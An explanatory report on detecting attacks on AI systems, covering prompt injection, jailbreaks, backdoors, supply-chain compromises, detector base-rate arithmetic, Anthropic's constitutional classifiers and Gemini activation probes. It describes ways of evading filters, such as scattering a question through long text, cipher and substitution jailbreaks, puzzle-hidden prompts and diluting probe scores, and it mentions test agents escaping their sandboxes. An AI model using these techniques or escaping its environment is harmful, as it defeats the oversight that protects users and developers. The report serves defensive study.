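# Detecting attacks on deployed AI systems and securing the environments in which AI is developed

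## What can be attacked, and what a detector can tell

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from people who want to misuse, manipulate or copy them. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Companies sell access to these models as chatbots, office assistants and coding tools. Many now work as agents, which use tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. Each of these uses gives an attacker a place to attack, and security engineers call the full set of these places the attack surface.

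Attackers can target the deployed system, which strangers can reach through its normal interface, or the environment in which developers build and test AI, where an attack can compromise a product before its release. In both places defenders rely on detectors, which are systems that score an input, an answer, an account or an event and raise an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. How useful an alarm is depends on arithmetic that people often get wrong, and on how hard attackers work to avoid setting it off.

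### One request, from user to answer

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to read the week's emails from a supplier and draft a reply. The worker signs in to an account and types the request. The application adds standing instructions from its developer (the system prompt), fetches the emails, and sends everything to the model as one stretch of text. The model may request a tool, such as a calendar search. The application runs the search, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This loop can run many times before the worker sees an answer.

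An attacker can act at nearly every step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for such attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on generative models by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control. The goals are to disrupt the service, make it work against its purpose, obtain private information, or get around the owner's restrictions on use. The attacker's control ranges from sending queries to altering the model.

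The user may be the attacker. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST classes it as a direct prompting attack because the attacker is the system's primary user and interacts with the model directly.

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else places instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, one of the supplier's emails might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, but it also uses "prompt injection" for some attacks by users, which blurs a useful distinction. These attacks exploit an old weakness in computing. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation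 (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, explains that current agents generally combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single input, with no clear separation. CAISI staff frequently got an agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send a user's files to a stranger, or write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

Some account holders can get harmful help from a model without tricking it. A fraudster can ask for a polite letter, a translation and a short script, each unremarkable, and combine them elsewhere. This falls outside NIST's misuse category, which covers attempts to circumvent technical restrictions. A detector that scores one message at a time has little evidence of the fraud to use. Any evidence would be in the account's activity over days or weeks.

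Distillation raises a similar difficulty. Here it means training one model on another's outputs without the owner's permission. The attacker sends many questions, all of which may be harmless, and collects the answers. The nearest NIST term is model extraction, in which an attacker submits queries to learn about a model's architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Distillation copies the model's behaviour and may not reveal any of its parameters.

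An attacker can also target the assistant long before the worker types anything. Someone who alters the data or software that developers use to build a system can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour or access that stays inactive until a trigger activates it or an attacker uses it. Vassilev and colleagues describe one way to do this through training data. Publishers of large datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change what they serve.

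### The development side

Developers also bring in outside material, and they often give it more power than an email has. An AI program needs many pieces of outside software, called dependencies, to run. Developers install these from public package registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A malicious package can run its code when a developer installs it or a program loads it, with the developer's access to files and networks.

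Model files also travel this way, because most organisations build on a large model that somebody else trained. A downloaded file may carry ordinary malicious code or a backdoor in its parameters. The backdoor is much harder to find, because engineers cannot audit parameters line by line as they can source code. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors survived further training by the downstream user, and others in which they survived additional safety training.

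Finished software then passes through a build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish it. The pipeline holds credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system. An attacker who steals a publishing credential can send altered software to everyone who installs the project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or data they trust. It can spread when the altered software steals the victims' own credentials.

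Coding agents also bring prompt injection into development environments. If an agent reads bug reports from strangers and can run commands on a developer's machine, instructions hidden in a report could cause it to run an attacker's commands.

Test environments are unusual because an incident there may involve no attacker. Developers put unreleased models into closed environments to find out what they can do, and an agent may get past the boundary on its own. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance's central distinction is between cybersecurity incidents, in which the system is the target, and "control incidents", in which the AI system is the source. The guidance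 treats actions that follow from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so they do not count as the agent's own departure from its task. An investigator may find the same commands in the logs in either case, and has to work out where the instruction came from.

Much of the development side falls outside NIST's taxonomy, which leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to older cybersecurity classifications. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may, in turn, miss prompt injections and unauthorised actions by agents. A stolen password and a malicious sentence in an email can lead to the same data theft but leave traces in different places.

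### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Detectors differ in what they score. A classifier is a trained model, usually a language model, that labels text as allowed or not allowed. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. Cruder detectors count events, such as an account's requests per hour. Someone has to set the score above which each detector raises an alarm.

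Take a classifier that gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.9, only the most suspicious conversations raise an alarm. Moving it down to 0.5 catches more attacks, and it also catches more harmless conversations that happen to resemble attacks, such as a chemistry student's homework. Two rates describe the outcome:

- The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the detector flags.
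- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.

A detector's detection rate and false positive rate are both 100% if it flags everything and both zero if it flags nothing. Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other. To improve one without worsening the other, engineers have to build a detector that better separates attacks from harmless cases.

A detector can fail by missing attacks or by raising false alarms. *MalTool* (2026) tested scanners on malicious and benign tools of the sort developers plug into agents. VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, raised no false alarms on the benign tools but missed nearly all the malicious ones. Another scanner flagged many tools in the benign set. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools by hand and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any.

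How likely an alarm is to be real depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is malicious. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.05%, so it catches 95 of the attacks and also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 alarms, or 1.9%, are real.

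The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With b at one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is far larger than the first, so improving the detection rate hardly helps. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth, 0.005%, would raise it to 16%. At five minutes per alarm, staff would need about 425 hours to review each day's 5,095 alarms and find 95 attacks.

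*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only around 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

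The invented false alarm rate is close to what a good production system reaches. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a screening system on a month of real traffic from December 2025, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). That share includes any true attacks, so the false alarm rate can hardly have been higher than 0.05%.

The base rate is far less certain, and it depends on what counts as malicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of user queries are malicious, but notes that this is only a proxy for how often a model misbehaves. At that rate, more than 99% of alarms from the detector in the illustration would be correct. For a much weaker detector, with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, 44% would be correct. The calculation is less reassuring when a defender is looking for something rarer and more serious, because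 a larger share of alarms would then be false.

Published evaluations mostly avoid the problem by testing on data full of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal agents. In test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied the share. The paper also examined its own detectors at lower attack rates. One of them ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time. With its threshold set to flag 80% of the attacks in its training data, and with 2% of sessions under attack, it produced 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that closely resembled attacks moved the proportion of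 alarms that were real between 4% and 12%.

Such a detector is still useful. In the illustration, attacks are nearly 1,900 times as concentrated in the flagged conversations as in ordinary traffic. Two-stage screening then runs a slower, more careful check on the flagged conversations. How much evidence a defender needs also depends on what an alarm triggers. Wrongly refusing an answer slightly irritates a harmless user, but wrongly closing an account may stop a business from working for a day. A defender who closes accounts automatically therefore needs far better evidence than one who sends them to a reviewer.

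### Attackers who adapt

The calculation so far has held the detection rate fixed. A fixed false alarm rate is a fair approximation, because harmless users have no reason to adapt to the detector's threshold, although their habits and tools do change. The detection rate is less stable, because an adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to evade it. A 95% detection rate on a fixed test set means that the detector recognises 95% of previously collected attacks, and an adaptive attacker will look for the kind it misses.

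CAISI measured how large the difference can be. Its staff tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks in which an agent meets injected instructions. The model had become much more resistant to known attacks, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, the staff then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the office tasks and holding others back for the test. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, and they also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings. The model is long out of date, but anyone who had read only the first result would have thought it fairly safe.

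Attackers also succeed more often when they keep trying. On five malicious tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each to 80% with 25. Similarly, if a detector catches 95% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 14 has about an even chance of getting at least one through. But thirteen alarms from one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm, provided that someone counts alarms by account and the attacker has not spread the attempts over several accounts.

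Defences have tended to look much better in their first evaluations than in later ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the twelve were detectors, and the most resistant of these still failed against 71% of attacks. The test was harsh. The researchers assumed ample computing power and gave their automated attacks on the detectors the detector's score after each try, which a careful company would not reveal. They still consider detectors worth having as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

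*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 newer, leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. That percentage is not comparable with CAISI's earlier ones, because it includes every failed experiment along the way. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model, and that success rates differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones too, so an attacker can develop an attack against a robust model and then use it on a weaker one.

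Guardrails also have a theoretical limit. EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search long and expensive, which in practice is usually their goal.

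A fixed test can mislead even when attackers don't adapt. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another. None did better than chance, including a design that had been almost perfect when trained and tested within the second collection. The detectors had apparently learned surface features of a dataset, such as fixed attack phrases, as well as or instead of the signs of a hijack. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, but acknowledge that this is slow, difficult work that people often skimp on.

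### The choice of cases

Test scores therefore need to be supplemented with records from real systems that show what an attacker did, which signal revealed the attack, how long it took and what the defenders changed. Nine cases supply such records, five from deployed systems and four from development. Each has a primary account by people who built the detector, found the flaw or investigated the events, and each shows a different place to look for an attack. The cases are not a representative sample and cannot show how common any kind of attack is, because attacks that nobody noticed have no primary account and companies choose what to disclose.

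| Case | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitutional classifiers | The text of requests and answers |
| The Gemini probes | The model's internal state |
| The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2025 | Email that an assistant reads |
| Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts | The conduct of an account over time |
| The distillation campaigns of 2026 | Patterns across many queries and accounts |
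| Model files and training data | Material that developers download |
| The LiteLLM compromise | Dependencies and the credentials within their reach |
| The Cline compromise | What a coding agent reads and what it may do |
| The incidents disclosed in July 2026 | The boundary between a test environment and the outside world |

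## Screening requests and answers: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic designed its constitutional classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a subject. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker in effect has a model without safeguards. The subject here is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot easily tell a wrong instruction from a right one, so a jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next is much less useful than a universal one.

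Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, roughly estimate how much a guarded model lowers a novice's chance of completing a project with many steps. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. With an unguarded model, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a guarded model, they assume full detail on 60% of steps and partial answers on the rest, which gives 77% per step and about 0.5% over 20 steps. The steps of a real project are not independent, and a person who fails can ask again, so the calculation is only an illustration. The calculation explains why Anthropic's tests count how many questions a single attack can get answered.

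### How the first system worked

Anthropic published the first version of its constitutional classifiers in early 2025, and later versions keep the same basic method. The method starts from a constitution, which here means a plain-English list of the content users may and may not have. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes how to acquire restricted chemicals and scale up their production, while the allowed content includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without a detailed list of allowed content, the classifier tends to refuse too many harmless requests on related topics.

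A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates more attacks. Anthropic adds harmless queries from contractors. When the rules change, engineers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting to collect real attacks.

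Two classifiers learn from this material. The input classifier reads the user's request before the model answers. It blocks forbidden questions, as well as attempts to set up a code that would make the answer meaningless to anyone who had not read the request.

The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. Chatbots show an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so a check at the end would come too late. After each token the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. In training, each example carries one label for the whole answer, and the classifier pays a penalty at every token:

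penalty = sum over all tokens t of BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, pₜ is the score at token t, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard measure that grows as the score moves away from the label. A second term preserves the classifier's ability to predict ordinary text. Over the first three quarters of training, pₜ shifts gradually from the current score to the highest score so far. This matches actual use, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

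Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the system stops answers soon enough. Their revised system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. In 1.17% of the attempts, the user would have read something harmful before the answer stopped.

### The prototype, the revised version and the public challenge

Anthropic recruited people to test a prototype of the classifiers through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. The 183 active testers together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Each had the same ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer them all.

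No tester succeeded. Of the 113 reports, nine contained more than six answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, and none contained more than five answers with full detail. One report seemed at first to show a success, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The best of the other attempts mostly exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a question so blandly that the answer was general science, and others drew out very long answers that scored points through length. Those scores probably overstate the harm. But testers earned their reward for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to push an attack further.

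More seriously, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the 3,000 hours are weak evidence about a system people would be willing to use.

Anthropic then built a revised version that covered only chemical weapons. For this version, Anthropic lengthened the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds, added more kinds of disguise to the training examples, and trained the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, the revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused 19 more than the model alone did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone.

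The paid testers had not attacked this version. The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks, although some of them used techniques absent from the training examples. Attackers who adapt to the defense usually succeed more often than a fixed set does.

Anthropic tested the classifiers in a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants who had passed at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

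The conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader showed them at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation its staff could investigate accounts that were repeatedly flagged and retrain the classifiers against new techniques. Even so, a few thousand hours of work by motivated outsiders were enough to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two government institutes looked for weaknesses in several iterations of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment.

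### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters the pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text, such as program code, and has the model put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer. For example, an answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless unless the reader knows from the request that the flavourings stand for chemical reagents. The first system was vulnerable to obfuscation because its output classifier did not read the request.

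Disguising a request to get past the classifiers makes the model's answers less accurate. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, using two such attacks. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may get much worse help with chemistry. However, the gap between the two scores suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

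Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, a single classifier that reads the request and then keeps rereading the growing answer alongside it. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer. Two further designs brought the cost down. The first put a small, cheap classifier in front of a larger one. The second, which became the production system, replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. The probe screens every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold the system calls a full classifier and combines the two scores:

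final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four designs. It counts an attack as high-risk if the attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
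| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

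The robustness ranking is based on very few high-risk attacks. If the production system had been exactly as vulnerable as the first design, testers would have found between three and four such attacks in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models, some of the questions and the rewards also changed between rounds. A cautious conclusion is that the production system is probably at least as hard to break as the first design, while using a small fraction of the computation. The absence of a universal jailbreak should also be interpreted carefully. Paid testers found none in the two-classifier design either, but experts working outside the rewards programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

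The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. But Anthropic's later rebuild of the first design refused 0.073%, so the new architecture reduced refusals by only about a third from that level. Both designs that used exchange classifiers without a probe refused less than the production system, and the probe's main contribution was to reduce the compute needed for screening.

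### The arithmetic of two stages

A two-stage system saves money because most traffic never reaches the expensive part. Write c₁ for the cost of the first stage per exchange, c₂ for the cost of the second, and e for the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates:

average cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

In the design with two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that total, so a lighter first stage could save more than escalating less. A probe adds almost no compute because it reuses numbers that the guarded model has to calculate anyway. With a probe as the first stage and an escalation rate of 5.5%, the total falls to about 0.055, or an eighteenth,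 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything.

Anthropic's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier alone, which uses the most computation of the four designs. The reduction is a little under 30-fold compared with the first design and eightfold compared with the pair of classifiers. Some of it came from newer models and better engineering, which alone cut the large classifier's computation to a third. The total overhead matters more to users of the service, and Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The revised 2025 version added 23.7% for the model it guarded.

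Two stages also help with the base-rate problem. In the previous section's hypothetical service, with 10 million conversations a day, the detector caught 95 of 100 attacks and raised about 5,000 false alarms. Suppose a second stage with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate checks those alarms. If the two stages err independently, about 90 real alarms and 50 false ones remain. The share of alarms that are real rises from 1.9% to 64%, and staff who spend five minutes on each alarm need about 12 hours a day instead of 425. The second stage also misses about five attacks that the first stage caught.

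It is optimistic to assume that the two stages make errors independently, because the 5,000 harmless conversations that reach the second stage are the ones that most resemble attacks, such as a toxicologist's question or a novelist's poisoning scene. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of everyday conversations may wrongly flag far more of these, particularly if it was trained on the same examples as the first stage. If it flagged 20% of them, 1,000 false alarms would remain and only 8% of alarms would be real.

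Shared errors do less harm when detecting attacks. The first stage may catch the obvious attacks, and the second stage would then catch more than 95% of those. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the pair can catch at most 95 of the 100.

For this reason, Anthropic sets its real first stage to escalate a much larger share of conversations than the one in the example. At a 5.5% escalation rate, the invented service would send 550,000 conversations a day to the second stage, and the 0.05% flagged at the end would be the 5,000. The example's second stage therefore corresponds to a further check on the conversations that Anthropic's production system flags.

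Combining different kinds of detector makes shared errors less likely. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's blocked more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. But Anthropic measured this agreement on attacks, while shared errors do the most damage on harmless traffic.

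### A theoretical limit on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter of this general kind can work for some models, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a long computation to open, with no known shortcut. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt.

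The hiding works because a program that generates text chooses each word partly at random. The attacker uses the digits of the puzzle to make those choices, so the resulting prompt has the same statistical pattern as an innocent one. A model with enough computing time can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the hidden request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle or detect that the prompt contains one.

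The theorem shows that such models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct is contrived, and nothing in their proof shows that Claude or any other commercial model would decode a hidden puzzle and obey it. They respond that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. The theorem also applies only to filters without full access to the model's internals. A probe reads those internals, so the theorem leaves open whether one would work.

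Anthropic's experience loosely fits the theory. A reconstruction attack also relies on the guarded model doing work that the filter does not, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently harder to get past.

Limiting a filter to a narrow subject does not solve this problem for requests, because a puzzle can hide a question about nerve agents as easily as any other, but it does help with answers. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters that holds even for filters that compute for longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm is difficult to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Production instructions for a known nerve agent, in plain English, are fairly easy to recognise. An attacker would therefore need the model to disguise its answer too, and to still do good chemistry while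 doing so. The operator could also block answers that the classifier cannot interpret.

None of this would be a guarantee. The objection is stronger when the forbidden subject is widened to include research with both good and bad uses, because experts may then disagree about whether even a clearly written answer is harmful.

### Changes to the deployed system in 2026

The range of forbidden subjects grew during 2026. Anthropic's filters for its 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company judged that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it could no longer be sure of this for newer ones. The same report says Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the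 chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and it may not be possible to tell which from the application.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it therefore blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked requests went to an older, weaker model instead of being refused, which made false alarms less annoying but no less frequent. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches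 by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use content, and it kept filtering requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

The cybersecurity classifier went through a faster version of the same cycle. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew the model worldwide until 1 July, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic did not change the model but trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. That figure covers only a technique Anthropic already knew about. The new classifier also flagged more harmless programming work, according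 to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

For the next model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a change in the rules, which now let users look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. A rule change like this can reduce false positives without making the detector any better at telling attacks from harmless work.

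Some failures came from gaps in the system around the classifiers, which a better classifier would not have closed. One was the fault that let 128 extra tokens through in the prototype test. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in another such failure, the biological weapons classifiers were not running on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

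Anthropic has also added a monitoring layer that asks the model itself, after each answer, for a short assessment of the conversation, including the type of harm and a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, found that self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. They measured it against that classifier, so the figures leave out attacks that both miss. At 1%, the invented service would have about 100,000 false alarms a day, far too many to act on automatically, and Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that the real-time classifiers still do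 the blocking. Self-assessment removes the gap in ability between filter and model that Ball and colleagues' main theorem depends on, but it relies on the judgement of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

On 19 October, an update to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, reported on an automated system that Anthropic had built to attack its own biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with the best human entries from rewards programmes that ran between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had run for weeks to months. An outsider might take longer, because they would also have to avoid having their accounts closed. Even so, 1,700 hours of human testing is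 much less reassuring if an automated system can find stronger attacks in two days.

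## Reading the model's internal state: the Gemini probes

Anthropic made its screening much cheaper by adding an activation probe, and Google DeepMind did similar work for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes which designs worked and which failed. Most of the failures involved data unlike the training examples.

### How a probe works

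A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms that list in a series of steps called layers. The fairly small open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, use between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers per token. Activations depend on the earlier words as well as the token itself, so the word "kill" produces different activations in a question about killing a frozen computer program than in one about killing a person.

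A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score at a token = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations at one layer, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and b is a constant. If there were three activations instead of thousands, with values 2, 1 and 4 and weights 1, −3 and 0.5, the score would be 2 − 3 + 2 + b, or 1 + b. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into an estimated probability of harm, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 5 means about 99%.

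Engineers find the probe's weights by running labelled harmful and harmless texts through the model and recording the activations. A standard program then adjusts the probe's weights, without changing the model, until the harmful texts score high and the harmless ones low. A few hundred examples can be enough, though Google DeepMind used about 3,200.

Like Anthropic's probe, these probes add almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, timed a larger probe, a neural network with 12.6 million parameters. It ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate text. The operator needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model only through its public interface can't add a probe.

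### Why long texts defeat simple probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because security staff make many of the same requests as attackers, such as asking the model to check code for weaknesses. The researchers studied only users' prompts and left the model's answers to future work.

The attacks in the training data were short, mostly under 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. To test the probes on long prompts, the researchers put harmful and harmless requests before, after or in the middle of large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

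A probe scores every token, but the system needs one score for the whole prompt. Combining the scores is called pooling, and the simplest method is to average them. Averaging can hide an attack in a long prompt. Suppose ten suspicious tokens score 5 and all the others score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.0005 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, although the maximum is 5 in both. Google DeepMind's averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

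An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns from the training data how much weight to give each token. A long prompt can contain so many ordinary tokens that they still outweigh the suspicious ones. If each suspicious token in the example counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, the weighted average is about 4.7 in the short prompt and only 0.07 in the long one. In the tests, the attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

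Taking the maximum prevents this dilution but invites false alarms, since every token in a harmless prompt is another chance to pass the threshold. If each harmless token does so with probability q, independently of the others, then for a prompt of n tokens:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

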